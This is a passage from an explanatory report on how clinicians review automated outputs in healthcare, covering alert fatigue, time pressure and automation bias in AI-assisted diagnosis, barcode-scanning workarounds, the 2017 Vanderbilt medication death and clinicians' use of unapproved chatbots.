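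Garcia was in hospital for a colonoscopy and routinely took Septra to prevent infections. He weighed 38.6 kg, and hospital policy required weight-based doses for children under 40 kg. Jenny Lucca, a resident, ordered 5 mg per kilogram, which the computer calculated as 193 mg. Septra tablets contain 160 mg of the drug used to set the dose. Another policy barred the pharmacist, Benjamin Chan, from approving the order because the two figures differed by more than 5%, so he texted Lucca to reorder 160 mg.

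Lucca typed "160" and clicked "Accept". The dose box defaulted to milligrams per kilogram for children under 40 kg, so she had ordered 160 mg for each of Garcia's 38.6 kilograms. That came to 6,176 mg, or 38½ tablets.

The software displayed an overdose alert and Lucca dismissed it. *Alert Fatigue*, a primer on the US government's patient-safety site, AHRQ PSNet, attributes the overdose largely to colleagues' advice to "just ignore the alerts". The advice was understandable because even giving a feverish child Tylenol every four hours triggered an alert, according to *The Doctor*, the chapter on Lucca in *The Digital Doctor*.

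The Digital Doctor's *The Pharmacist* explains that every order also needed a pharmacist's approval before it reached a nurse. The new order passed this check, and a pharmacy robot then packed the tablets as a single dose. Rough Type, a technology blog, argues that a human pharmacist or technician would almost certainly have noticed something wrong.

The dose seemed like a lot to the nurse, Brooke Levitt, and she thought of asking the head nurse, who was busy, according to WGBH's *When Technology and Patient Care Collide* (2016). Instead, she scanned the barcode on the first pill, and the system confirmed the dose. She wondered whether Garcia might be on a research programme, but she unwrapped the tablets and he swallowed them. Hours later he had a seizure and stopped breathing, according to EyeWorld, but he survived.

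The barcode system checked the tablets against the order, so it could have caught the wrong drug but not an absurd order. Levitt took the match as evidence that the dose was right. In this account, the alert was the only automated check that compared the dose with a normal one, and Lucca had learned to dismiss such alerts. Her override let the erroneous order through, and staff who trusted the system then gave the patient the dose.

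One case cannot show how often this happens. Wachter also said in a UCSF interview, *Robert Wachter Examines Highs and Lows of Digitizing Health Care* (2015), that patients are far safer with computers than without them.

### Whether clinicians take the easiest action

Clinicians may dismiss alerts and accept recommendations because, in each case, doing so takes less effort than the alternative. Keeping the ibuprofen order takes a click or two, while changing it means choosing another painkiller and perhaps explaining the change to the patient. Accepting the thyroid flag is easier than overriding it, because the endocrinologist can simply refer the patient for a biopsy but has to document and defend an override.

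*Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers 2,361 alerts about painkillers such as ibuprofen for patients whose genes make them process these drugs slowly. Clinicians overrode 60% of the alerts when the patient had used such a drug before and only 4% when the patient had not. This may be because continuing a familiar drug is easier than changing it, or because clinicians had a medical reason to continue a drug the patient had already taken without trouble, and the figures don't show which.

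Making an alert harder to dismiss did not make prescribers heed it more often in a 2006–2007 study of alerts about painkillers that interact with warfarin. One group of prescribers had to respond to a customised alert, while the other saw an ordinary passive one. Prescribers dropped the interacting drug after 25% of the customised alerts and 28% of the passive ones. This result doesn't support the idea that clinicians override alerts because it takes less effort than heeding them, though responding to the customised alert may still have been less trouble than changing the prescription.

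The idea that clinicians do whatever takes the least effort also doesn't easily explain the differences between them. In Ancker's study, nurse practitioners were more than four times as likely as physicians to accept drug alerts from the same software, although both groups accepted very few. Levitt didn't obviously choose the easy course either when she unwrapped 39 tablets, though interrupting a busy superior may well have been harder for her. But if effort includes embarrassment, thought and the risk of blame, almost any decision can be called the easiest after the fact.

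A simpler explanation is that clinicians respond to software roughly as often as they expect it to be right. Psychologists call this tendency probability matching, and Ancker and colleagues mention it. It would account for why clinicians dismiss alerts that are usually false and accept diagnoses from tools that are usually correct, without reference to effort. It also fits the finding that repeated alerts, which are probably less informative, get fewer responses.

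Both explanations are probably partly right. An experiment could separate them by keeping the alert and its accuracy the same and changing only what happens if the doctor does nothing. The ibuprofen order would stand in one version and lapse in the other. If effort matters much, fewer patients should end up with ibuprofen in the second version.

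## How time pressure and staffing reduce review

Suppose a reviewer has 480 minutes a day to review a diagnostic tool's outputs. A full check takes four minutes, and accepting an output without checking it takes half a minute. The reviewer can fully check 120 cases a day. With 200 cases, the reviewer can fully check only about 108 and has to accept the rest unchecked to finish the list.

| Cases per day | Fully checked | Accepted unchecked | Average time per case | Wrong outputs that get through |
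|---|---|---|---|---|
| **120** | 120 (100%) | 0 | 4 minutes | about 1 |
| **200** | 108 (54%) | 92 | 2.4 minutes | about 3 |
| **300** | 94 (31%) | 206 | 1.6 minutes | about 5 |

The last column assumes that the tool is wrong 2% of the time, that a full check catches 60% of wrong outputs, and that the reviewer cannot tell in advance which outputs need checking.

If *n* is the number of cases and *x* the number of full checks, then 4*x* + 0.5(*n* − *x*) = 480. Accepting an output without checking it still takes half a minute, so every seven extra cases reduces the number of full checks by one. The reviewer with 300 cases therefore checks fewer outputs than the reviewer with 120, as well as a smaller share of them.

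The rules are the same in all three rows, and the reviewer signs every case. The hospital's records would show complete review throughout, although two-thirds of the reviews in the last row are nominal. The effect on patients depends on how much the full checks were helping them. A reviewer who sometimes changes correct outputs will also make fewer of those mistakes when there is less time to check.

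### From saved time to a new norm

A hospital can raise a reviewer's caseload from 120 to 300 without anyone deciding to weaken review. When the hospital introduces the tool, reviewers fully check every output. The tool seems to work well, and someone estimates how much time it could save. The hospital then treats that time as spare capacity and adds cases. Leaving a post vacant has the same effect. Two reviewers with 120 cases each can check everything, but if one leaves and the other takes all 240, the remaining reviewer can fully check only about 102.

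By then the average review takes about two minutes, and the department starts to expect that speed. The only reviewer who still follows the original procedure, spending four minutes on each case, will look slow because they finish 120 of a list of 200 and leave 80 for colleagues.

This sequence is hypothetical, but projections of saved time are common. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* used past mammograms from five British screening services to simulate replacing the second of two human readers with Google's AI. Reading time fell by 32%, and the simulated system detected more cancers. A manager could reasonably want to use the saved time to clear a backlog, but the projection holds only if the remaining reader reads as carefully as before.

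Some tools also take up time. An AI assistant that suggested diagnoses lengthened simulated consultations from an average of 329 seconds to 364, according to *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*. Over 30 consultations, that would add about 17 minutes to a doctor's day. Other tools save time. The review *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* includes a randomised trial of 238 physicians in which one program that drafts notes from the conversation cut documentation time by 9.5%. If a hospital raises caseloads based on estimated time savings, before measuring how much time its own staff save, its reviewers may not have time for the extra cases.

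Janhonen, Saadeh and colleagues (2025) argue, on ethical grounds rather than from measurements, that productivity pressure can lead clinicians to let a tool sold as decision support decide for them. They say this happens whatever anyone intends if no clinician could assess the basis of a recommendation in the time available. *The Misguided Expectations of Human Overseers in AI in Healthcare* (2025), a commentary based on workshops and ethnographic research in hospitals, argues that making physicians the "human overseer" adds another job to their existing burdens, including continual training in digital skills.

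### Four theories of organisational drift

The Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen described this kind of drift in a 1997 safety paper, long before hospitals bought AI. He pictured an organisation as working within three boundaries, beyond which it goes bankrupt, its staff have more work than they can bear, or the work stops being safe. Managers try to avoid bankruptcy and staff try to avoid overload, so both tend to move the work towards the safety boundary. In the example, the hospital saves money by assigning 300 cases, and the reviewer gets home on time by accepting 206 of them unchecked.

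The safety boundary is harder to see than the others. A hospital soon notices overspending, and staff know when they are exhausted, but they may discover the safety boundary only by crossing it. *It's time to step it up*, an article urging healthcare investigators to make more use of safety science, lists Rasmussen's model among the theories they could use. Investigators who use the model examine decisions by managers and policymakers as well as the person who made the final mistake.

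Rasmussen and the anaesthetist Richard Cook applied the model to hospitals in 2005. They borrowed the phrase "going solid" from power-plant operators, who use it for a boiler that is completely full of water and has lost the cushion of steam that absorbs changes in pressure. A hospital with no empty beds has lost a similar cushion. A patient cannot leave intensive care until a ward discharges someone, so delays quickly spread through the hospital. A reviewer with a full list also has no slack, and if one difficult case takes an extra 20 minutes, the reviewer has to give up about six full checks.

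The clinical support for these two models is mainly descriptive. *Know Your Client and Know Your Team*, a study of how nurses keep patients safe when they move between care settings, uses Cook and Rasmussen's version and reports that nurses often work at the margins of acceptable performance. It also warns that regulating nurses too tightly can produce more violations, because staff need some flexibility with unusual patients. The study supports the claim that clinicians work close to the boundary, but to show that they had migrated there, researchers would need to measure the same unit repeatedly as its workload rose.

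The sociologist Diane Vaughan explained why people stop noticing such a change. Her 1996 book on the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* describes how engineers found damage to the seals of the booster rockets after several flights. Because the shuttles kept returning safely, NASA came to regard the damage as an acceptable risk, until a seal failed in 1986 and seven astronauts died. Vaughan called this gradual acceptance the normalisation of deviance. A tool that is right 98% of the time reassures reviewers in the same way, since 49 of every 50 recommendations they accept unchecked are correct.

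In medicine, the evidence for Vaughan's theory comes largely from case histories. The 2013 overdose in San Francisco fits it well, because colleagues had advised the resident to ignore the alerts. But people usually write such histories after a patient is harmed, so it is hard to judge from them how often shortcuts become normal without anything going wrong.

Erik Hollnagel, a psychologist who studies safety, argued in a 2009 book that people can't maximise speed and care at once and constantly give up some of one for the other. He called this the efficiency-thoroughness trade-off. On this view, a reviewer who takes shortcuts to finish the list will usually get away with it, but the same habit will sometimes let a wrong output through. An investigator who looks only at the day of the error will blame the reviewer for doing what the department had relied on for months.

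Hollnagel's theory is the easiest of the four to test, at least in part, because it implies that people with less time will tend to be less accurate. Experiments on clinicians working without AI have had mixed results. In *The PERFORM Study*, residents answered 73.2% of obstetrics and gynaecology questions correctly without a time limit and 49.6% with one. The second figure rose to 56.5% after adjusting for question difficulty. In *Cognitive Frame and Time Pressure as Moderators Of Clinical Reasoning*, by contrast, time pressure had no detectable effect on whether emergency physicians thought of a particular diagnosis, although the way the researchers framed the case did have an effect.

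### The pathology experiment

If time pressure makes a reviewer's own judgment worse, relying more on the tool may be sensible. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when experts have both less time and an AI that is often wrong. They recruited 28 people who worked in pathology, 25 of them pathologists and most with more than 15 years' experience. The participants estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. Laboratories need this figure because a genetic test can miss a mutation if the sample contains too few tumour cells.

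Participants first made the estimates alone. Two weeks later they repeated them with predictions from a real AI model, which was highly accurate on about half of the images and substantially wrong on many of the rest. In each round, they assessed half of the images with a ten-second countdown.

Rosbach and colleagues counted a case of automation bias when a participant's unaided assessment was on the correct side of a 25% threshold but moved to the wrong side after the participant saw a wrong prediction. This happened in 19 of 280 assessments (about 7%) in each condition, with and without the countdown. Time pressure therefore did not make automation bias more frequent, although 38 cases are too few to rule out a modest effect.

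The errors did appear to become more severe. In those cases, participants' final estimates were off by an average of 19.4 percentage points without the countdown and 27.8 points with it. Rosbach and colleagues report no significance test for this comparison, and the estimates varied so widely that chance could easily explain the gap. Some of the 38 changes may also not have been caused by the AI. Pathologists often disagree about tumour percentages, and one person's estimate for the same image might cross the threshold two weeks later without any prompting.

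There is firmer evidence that participants relied on the AI more when rushed. The researchers measured reliance as how far each person moved from their own first estimate towards the AI's, from 0 (ignoring the prediction) to 1 (adopting it). The average rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it, a statistically significant difference. More experienced participants relied on the AI less, with reliance falling by about 0.06 for each step up the study's four bands of experience, the same amount by which the countdown raised it.

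On average, the participants did well out of the AI even under pressure:

| Average error, in percentage points | Without countdown | With countdown |
|---|---|---|
| **Alone** | 13.6 | 15.3 |
| **With AI** | 11.7 | 12.2 |

Rushed participants with AI were more accurate than unhurried participants without it, though practice may have helped because the AI round always came second. Average accuracy does not show the cases in which an expert was right and then changed to a wrong answer, so a department that looked only at the average would conclude that the AI had solved its time problem.

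Rosbach and colleagues point out that pathologists usually feel rushed because they have many cases, not because a clock is counting down. A pathologist with a long list can choose to spend four minutes on one case and half a minute on another. The experiment gave every image the same ten seconds, so it could not show how well pathologists divide their time.

### Other experiments on workload and reliance

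Research outside medicine is no more consistent. Rosbach and colleagues cite one study in which people relied more on automation under time constraints and another in which they relied on it less. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), an experiment on decisions made with AI advice, people who took longer were better at keeping their own answer when the AI was wrong, but they also rejected more of its correct advice. If more time has the same effect on clinicians, they would catch a larger share of wrong outputs but also wrongly change a larger share of correct ones. However, decision times were not randomly assigned in that experiment, and people may have taken longer because the question was hard.

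Workload can also rise without a deadline. In the prescribing experiment by Lyell and colleagues, neither complexity nor interruptions changed the size of the students' automation bias, but both manipulations may have been too mild. The complex scenarios contained 17 pieces of clinical information instead of six, yet students working without alerts missed 48% of the prescribing errors in them, compared with 46% in the simple ones. Students interrupted to calculate a dose could still see the half-finished order on the screen and had plenty of time to resume. Lyell and colleagues acknowledge that more demanding competing tasks might have changed the result. But they also cite a 2014 experiment by Goddard and colleagues in which harder cases did not make general practitioners more likely to accept wrong advice. That result is harder to attribute to a mild manipulation, because the harder cases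 did reduce the practitioners' unaided accuracy.

Field data on alerts do not settle the question either, because Ancker and colleagues measured workload only in yearly totals. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, hospital staff name time pressure as a cause of alert fatigue. They may be right about their own experience, but an interview can't separate the effect of being busy from the effect of seeing useless alerts.

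### Reading times in German breast screening

The most detailed evidence on reading times in routine care comes from Germany. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers 461,818 women screened at 12 sites. Two radiologists read each mammogram independently and could choose, case by case, whether to use a viewer with AI from Vara, a company some of whose staff co-wrote the study. The AI labelled more than half of the examinations "normal" before anyone read them. If a radiologist passed an examination as normal that the AI had rated highly suspicious, the viewer showed an alert prompting them to reconsider.

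Radiologists using the AI viewer spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations tagged normal, 30 seconds on those without a label and 99 seconds on those that triggered the alert. The viewer also had a tab that lined up the normal-tagged examinations for faster reading. Some of the difference would exist without AI, because a clear mammogram takes less time to read than a doubtful one. The researchers could not time radiologists in the control group, so they could not tell how much of the difference the label caused.

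The overall cancer detection rate was higher with AI despite the faster reading, at 6.7 per 1,000 women compared with 5.7 without it, after adjustment for differences between the groups. If radiologists spent less time on healthy women and more on doubtful images, that may be a desirable effect of the tool.

The published counts allow a rough comparison of the examinations where a missed cancer would be hardest to notice. In the AI group, radiologists found 20 cancers among 154,891 examinations tagged normal, or 1.3 per 10,000. In the control group, they found 25 among 107,164 examinations that the AI had also classed as normal, or 2.3 per 10,000. One would expect this difference if the label made radiologists less thorough. Eisemann and colleagues say that such labels may exploit automation bias, in their case to reduce needless recalls of healthy women.

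But these numbers are small and unadjusted, and the study was not randomised. Some radiologists saw the AI's label in the worklist before they chose a viewer. They may have moved suspicious-looking examinations to the ordinary viewer, which would put those cancers in the control group. The comparison is only a reason to investigate further.

The study measured reading times and cancers, not staffing. Fewer staff or longer lists leave less time for each case, but the claim that they lead to poorer review of AI outputs is an inference from separate findings. Time limits make some clinicians less accurate, rushed pathologists moved closer to the AI's answer, and German radiologists spent less time on images labelled normal. None of these studies varied staffing or list length and counted how many wrong outputs the reviewers caught. A hospital could test this by adding known errors to lists of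 different lengths.

### Abandoning the tool

Clinicians with too little time may also stop using a tool, as happened in a British trial of a stethoscope that records heart sounds and an electrocardiogram for 15 seconds. The device sends the recordings to AI software that reports signs of heart failure, atrial fibrillation (an irregular heart rhythm) and valve disease. Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues (2026), in *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)*, randomly assigned 96 general practices to receive the device and training, and 109 to continue as usual. The protocol let each clinician decide when to use the device.

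The 972 users of the AI stethoscope recorded only 12,725 examinations in a year, about 13 each. According to the British Heart Foundation's *AI stethoscope can detect three heart conditions in 15 seconds*, 70% of the practices had stopped using the device or were using it infrequently after 12 months. Practices with the stethoscope diagnosed heart failure at 0.94 times the rate of those without it (95% confidence interval 0.86 to 1.02), so the trial found no benefit from introducing it.

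In *AI-enabled stethoscopes show promise for improving diagnosis of cardiovascular conditions*, Kelshiker told Medcalf that use of the stethoscope declined in some practices because it added steps to routine care and worked poorly with electronic records. *Workload and workflow implications*, a review of decision support in general practice, similarly mentions clinicians who worried that using the software would take time away from patients still waiting. The stethoscope trial did not compare busy practices with quiet ones, so the role of time pressure is again an inference, though here the investigators' own explanation supports it.

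Patients whose doctors did use the stethoscope were 2.33 times as likely to be diagnosed with heart failure as similar patients in the control practices. This is weaker evidence than it appears that the device works when doctors use it, as the biostatistician Thomas Lumley explains in StatsChat's *Waiting for the details* (2026). The researchers could link only about half of the examined patients to their records, and they matched these with apparently similar patients elsewhere. Doctors had chosen whom to examine, probably including many patients they already suspected of having heart disease, so the comparison no longer has the protection of randomisation.

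As with alerts and recommendations, the easiest response differs between the two tools. A radiologist can agree with the "normal" label on the worklist, while a general practitioner can choose not to use the stethoscope. The same shortage of time could plausibly lead radiologists to accept the label too often and general practitioners to use the stethoscope too little.

Doctors who stopped using the device spared some patients needless worry and tests, but probably missed early diagnoses in others. According to the British Heart Foundation, two-thirds of the patients it flagged for suspected heart failure turned out not to have the condition after a blood test or heart scan.

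## Workarounds in hospitals and clinics

General practitioners in the stethoscope trial could stop using the device, but a nurse who must scan a barcode before giving a drug does not have that option. If the scan fails, the nurse can delay the drug, spend time fixing the fault or find another way to meet the software's requirement.

### How a workaround forms and lasts

Suppose a ward requires nurses to scan a patient's wristband before every dose, but the cart that holds the scanner doesn't fit through the door of one room. A nurse who is late giving a patient an antibiotic prints a copy of the patient's barcode, tapes it to the doorframe and scans that instead. The patient gets the drug without further delay, and the software records a correct scan.

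Colleagues see the taped barcode and start using it. A new nurse learns the workaround alongside the official procedure and may not know which is which. The ward's figures show complete scanning and punctual doses, so managers plan the next rota around the speed the workaround allows and see no reason to buy a narrower cart. If someone removed the barcode, doses would run late and the ward would seem to have got worse. This is a form of the organisational drift that Rasmussen described, but it begins with a specific obstacle, in this case the width of the cart.

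Researchers define workarounds differently. Bianchi and Ghirotto (2021), in *Nurses’ perspectives on workarounds in clinical practice*, call them violations of rules that may prevent harm. A Dutch study, *Factors associated with workarounds in barcode‐assisted medication administration in hospitals*, calls them "informal temporary practices" for handling exceptions, although some workarounds, such as placing a barcode on a doorframe, can last for years.

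How researchers define a workaround affects what they count. Debono's 2013 review, *Nurses’ workarounds in acute healthcare settings*, sometimes had to consider the reason for an action before classifying it. If a nurse didn't check a patient's identity band because the check took too long, the review counted that as a workaround. By that logic, forgetting the check would be an error. The review also includes a study of nurses who avoided reporting errors by redefining what an error was.

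### Barcode scanning in five hospitals

The best-known study of workarounds is *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems* (Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues, 2008). In these systems, the nurse scans the drug and the patient's wristband, and the software warns of a mismatch with the order. The researchers studied five American hospitals between 2003 and 2006. They watched and shadowed nurses, interviewed staff, attended meetings about the systems and took part in one hospital's formal analysis of how its process could fail. They also examined a month of override logs from four of the hospitals, covering 307,698 doses.

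A study of barcode scanning for medication identified 15 types of workaround. In seven, staff left out a step, such as scanning the patient. In another, they recorded a drug as given before the patient had taken it. In the other seven, they added or changed a step. For example, some nurses wore several patients' barcodes on their sleeves, and others carried several patients' drugs on one cart.

Koppel and colleagues also listed 31 probable causes, grouped under technology, tasks, organisation, patients and surroundings. Batteries died, wireless connections dropped, and patients chewed or soaked their wristbands. Some drug barcodes were unreadable because someone had covered them with a sticker reminding staff to scan the barcode. Nurses also named inadequate staffing. Most causes could lead to several workarounds, and giving a drug without scanning it had 19 probable causes. Fixing only the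 scanners would therefore leave many of the reasons for skipping a scan in place.

Some workarounds repair a bad design, some remove a needed check, and many do both. These examples come from the study, with the last column drawn from what each scan or alarm is for:

| Workaround | Problem it solves | Check it removes |
|---|---|---|
| **Overriding the scanner to give two 20 mg tablets** | The software accepts only one 40 mg tablet | Little, if the nurse compares the labels with the order |
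| **Scanning one packet twice** | The dose comes in two packets | Whether the second packet holds the same drug and strength |
| **Scanning a spare patient barcode** | The cart is too big for the room, or the patient is asleep | Whether the drug is going to the right patient |
| **Muting the alarm** | The noise disturbs patients | The audible warning of a wrong drug or patient |

The two-tablet override mostly fixes a practical problem, because the nurse still checks the drug and records why the scan failed. The spare barcode also solves a practical problem, but it defeats the main purpose of scanning a wristband, which is to confirm the patient's identity. A hospital that bans spare barcodes without replacing the cart will probably get late doses or a different workaround.

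Staff may also use workarounds to cope with shortages that better software could not fix. At a referral hospital in Malawi, nurses who lacked supplies dissolved antibiotics in saline instead of the proper liquid and sometimes gave less than the prescribed dose. *An exploration of workarounds and their perceived impact on antibiotic stewardship* reports that the nurses recognised harmful effects, but concludes that the workarounds were not their fault.

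### How often staff bypass the scanner

In this setting, an override means recording a drug as given without a confirming scan. Koppel and colleagues found that nurses did this for 10.3% of drugs and on 4.2% of the occasions when they gave drugs to a patient. These rates don't measure how common workarounds were, because they include cases where a nurse carefully read a torn label by eye but exclude cases where someone scanned a barcode on a doorframe, which the software logged as a success. If a hospital pressures staff to reduce overrides, the rate could fall simply because they switch to workarounds that the software doesn't log as overrides.

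The scanners did catch mistakes. Over a later year at the four hospitals, staff apparently changed the drug or patient after 23,828 mismatch alerts, nearly four for every 1,000 drugs or patients checked. In the month of logs, staff gave 24,620 doses after reporting only that something would not scan. If mismatches were equally common among these doses, the scanner would have given no warning for almost 100 of them, though nurses may have caught some by reading the label.

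Later fieldwork suggests that the problem has persisted. In the Dutch study, observers who did not reveal their purpose watched nurses in four hospitals between 2014 and 2016. An earlier analysis of the same observations found at least one workaround in more than half of medication administrations, and the odds of a medication error were about three times as high in those administrations. Workarounds may not have caused all of that increase, since a complicated prescription or a chaotic shift could lead to both.

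Mulac and colleagues (2021) observed nurses in a Norwegian hospital, who failed to scan 29% of drugs and 20% of wristbands. Patient Safety Solutions' *Barcoding Better Not So Fast* (2021), which discusses their study, also describes the first nurse its author watched using a new barcode system. The drug's label was smudged, so the nurse copied one from the ordering software and scanned that. The scan compared the order with itself, so it could not reveal a wrong drug.

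Better equipment would remove some of the reasons for workarounds, but not all of them. *Facilitators and Barriers Associated With the Use of Barcode Technologies*, a 2025 review of qualitative studies, still lists unusable barcodes, inflexible software and distractions among the obstacles. It also reports that staff found scanning more accurate and consistent than paper, and in some cases faster.

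### The 2017 death at Vanderbilt

On 26 December 2017, a 75-year-old woman recovering from a brain haemorrhage was waiting for a scan at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville. She was claustrophobic, so a doctor ordered Versed, a sedative. RaDonda Vaught, a nurse who was helping wherever the unit needed her, went to get it from an automated drug-dispensing cabinet on the ward.

Such a cabinet normally releases a drug only after a pharmacist has reviewed the order, but in an emergency a nurse can use its override function to skip that review. A pharmacist had approved the Versed order ten minutes earlier, but Vaught could not find the drug under the patient's name. She switched to override, typed "VE" and took the first drug on the list, vecuronium, which paralyses the muscles, including those needed for breathing. The cabinet searched by generic name by default, and the generic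 name of Versed is midazolam.

Vaught was talking to a trainee as she searched. A red box on the screen warned that overrides were for urgent orders, and the vial's cap warned of a paralysing agent. She read the mixing instructions on the back of the vial but did not recheck the name. The hospital had not yet introduced barcode scanning in radiology, so she could not scan the vial against the order. Vaught gave the injection and left. The emergency call came half an hour after she had taken the vial from the cabinet, and the patient died early the next morning. Vaught told the medical team about her mistake as soon as a colleague showed her which drug she had given.

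Vaught later told Tennessee's nursing board that nurses at Vanderbilt used overrides every day, even to get a bag of fluids. She said the hospital had told them to do so to avoid delays while it changed its record system. She was defending herself, but she was not the only nurse who used overrides this way. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), a non-profit organisation, had long considered cabinet overrides a potential problem. It wrote in *Safety Enhancements Every Hospital Must Consider* that an error like Vaught's "could happen anywhere" given weaknesses commonly found in hospitals. A nurse who overrides the cabinet for routine supplies can learn little about whether a particular drug is dangerous from a warning that overrides are for urgent orders.

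The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs the Medicare insurance programme, published the inspectors' findings in its *Statement of Deficiencies and Plan of Correction* (2018). The inspectors found that the hospital's policy on high-risk drugs did not explain how staff should monitor patients after giving these drugs. The hospital had also failed to report the death to the state health department. The medical examiner's office had heard only that there might have been a medication error and declined to investigate because a scan had confirmed the brain haemorrhage.

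According to Becker's Hospital Review's *CMS threatens to terminate Vanderbilt's Medicare contract after fatal medication error*, inspectors concluded that Vanderbilt's failures had put all its patients at immediate risk. NewsChannel 5's *Vandy patient dies after nurse gives lethal dose of wrong drug* reports that CMS later accepted a correction plan, which allowed Medicare payments to continue.

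The hospital removed vecuronium from the drugs that nurses could take by override, but left rocuronium, another paralysing drug, on the list. Its managers argued that a delay in an emergency could harm patients more than the risk of another mix-up. They may be right, and the danger of delay is why a hospital cannot simply abolish overrides. But it could use a different override function for paralysing drugs than for bags of fluid.

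Prosecutors charged Vaught with reckless homicide. In 2022, a jury convicted her of gross neglect of an impaired adult and of criminally negligent homicide, a lesser offence than the original homicide charge. A judge sentenced her to three years' probation. The hospital faced no criminal charges. It attributed the error to a staff member who had "bypassed multiple safety mechanisms", in a statement carried by Nashville Medical News (*Vanderbilt Comments on Patient Error, CMS Corrective Action Plan*).

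ECRI, a patient-safety organisation, opposed the prosecution. Its *Avoiding the blame game in preventing medical errors* argues that punishment cannot prevent unintended mistakes and will lead people to hide them. The second claim is stronger, because Vaught reported her own error within hours, and a nurse who expected a homicide charge might have kept quiet. Prosecutors could answer that she had ignored repeated warnings, and that any nurse should read the name on a vial.

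Both accounts of the death are partly right. Routine overrides explain why Vaught bypassed the pharmacist's review, but not why she failed to read the label. That failure does not excuse the hospital for having no scanner in radiology. If a hospital dismisses one nurse but leaves routine overrides in place, it still depends on the next nurse to read every vial.

### Reviews that exist only on paper

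Workarounds also corrupt the records that hospitals use to judge whether staff review automated outputs. The simplest example is a stock reason for an override, such as "Clinician Reviewed" in the American pharmacists' alert logs. In Koppel's barcode logs, 24,620 doses were recorded as ones that "would not scan", more than three-quarters of the drug overrides with a stated reason. That reason does not show whether the problem was the barcode, the scanner or the nurse's technique, or whether the nurse tried to scan the dose at all.

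Some hospitals require a second nurse to confirm the name and dose of a high-risk drug, but this may not help. Koppel and colleagues found that some nurses confirmed without looking. The software then records that two people agreed when at most one of them checked the drug.

Staff also work under each other's logins. Hassidim and colleagues (2017) surveyed 299 medical staff and students, and nearly three-quarters, including all 45 residents, said they had used a colleague's password to enter medical records. Common reasons were having no account or having one that did not let them do their work. The respondents were volunteers, so the true rate may be lower. If a resident dismisses a drug alert under a senior doctor's login, the log attributes the decision to the senior doctor. A hospital that uses such logs to find out who overrides alerts or who needs training will identify the wrong person.

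Copying old notes saves time, and some repetition is harmless because a patient's past operations don't change. But copying is so common that it is hard to tell from a note what the clinician assessed that day. Wang and colleagues (2017) analysed 23,630 progress notes at a San Francisco hospital and found that clinicians had typed only 18% of the text. They had copied 46%, and the software had imported the rest. In a much larger study of one American health system, Steinkamp and colleagues (2022) found that half the text in patients' notes duplicated earlier text about the same patient.

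Neither study measured how much of the copied text was wrong, but a copied diagnosis that is out of date can mislead both a reviewer and any software that reads the notes. If a risk tool takes "possible heart failure" from Monday's note and a doctor checks its output against Thursday's note, the two may agree only because Thursday's note was copied from Monday's.

Staff can also silence warnings or work out of sight of them. Some muted the barcode alarms to let patients sleep, and others left the cart in the corridor, where they could not see its alerts. Koppel and colleagues did not count how often either happened. Override logs would not reveal these workarounds, because a nurse who never notices an alert may continue without recording a reason.

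### Unapproved chatbots

When a hospital offers no suitable software, a doctor who wants a second opinion at night can open a chatbot on a phone. Researchers call the use of AI tools without an organisation's approval "shadow AI".

Estimates of how common it is vary widely. *General practitioners' adoption of generative artificial intelligence in clinical practice* (Blease, Hagström and colleagues, 2025) surveyed British general practitioners. *Patterns of AI Use in Clinical Work by Hospitalists* (Bagla, Hanna and colleagues, 2026) surveyed doctors and other clinicians who treat inpatients at one large American hospital. Wolters Kluwer (2026), which sells decision support and so has an interest in the result, commissioned a survey of American health workers.

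| Survey | Respondents | Result |
|---|---|---|
| **Blease and colleagues**, January 2025 | 1,005 general practitioners | 25% had used generative AI in clinical practice |
| **Bagla and colleagues**, August–September 2025 | 54 of a hospital's 70 inpatient clinicians | 67% used AI that the hospital had not endorsed |
| **Wolters Kluwer**, December 2025 | More than 500 health workers, half of them administrators | 17% had used unauthorised AI at work |

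The survey at Bagla's hospital counted any use of AI, while the Wolters Kluwer survey counted only use that respondents admitted was against the rules. Most users at Bagla's hospital turned to AI less than a quarter of the time. Of the 36 users, 28 relied on OpenEvidence, a free service for American clinicians that draws its answers from medical literature, and only four on ChatGPT. More than 40% of the Wolters Kluwer respondents knew of colleagues who used unapproved tools, according to Healthcare Dive, but several may have been thinking of the same colleague.

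In Blease's survey, 25% of respondents used generative AI, up from 20% a year earlier. This figure does not measure unapproved use, because many respondents were partners who run their own practices, and it is unclear whose approval they would need. Still, 71% of the users had used ChatGPT, and 95% of all respondents had received no training in generative AI from their employer.

Clinicians often say they use these tools to save time. In the Wolters Kluwer survey, 45% of the care providers who had used unapproved tools gave a faster workflow as their main reason. Among the British users, 71% said AI reduced their workload. Clinicians also use AI for clinical judgment: 27% of the British users had asked for possible diagnoses and 24% for treatment options. At the American hospital, 31 of the 36 users had done each of these. About one in ten respondents to the Wolters Kluwer survey had used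 an unapproved tool in direct patient care, according to EMARKETER.

*Shadow AI in Swedish Health Care* (Petersson, Irgang and colleagues, 2026) analysed written answers from 357 physicians who used AI at work. Some described ChatGPT as a colleague they could discuss rare conditions and puzzling symptoms with. One had entered a patient's history and test results without identifying details. Another had turned complex radiology reports into letters that patients could understand. The answers date from around the start of 2024. The survey excluded physicians who did not use AI, so it cannot show how common these uses are.

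Petersson and colleagues treat clinical use of general chatbots as unauthorised under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, because no one has assessed the chatbots as medical devices. However, the regulation mainly puts duties on manufacturers, so how it applies to a doctor who consults a chatbot privately is less clear than they suggest. They also argue that a ban alone is unlikely to work. The physician benefits immediately, while the hospital bears much of the legal and security risk.

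The British survey offers limited support for this argument. The 35 general practitioners whose employers had prohibited generative AI were more likely to use it than those whose employers had not. The prohibition may not have caused this, because employers may have banned the tools after noticing that staff used them, or users may have been more likely to know the rules.

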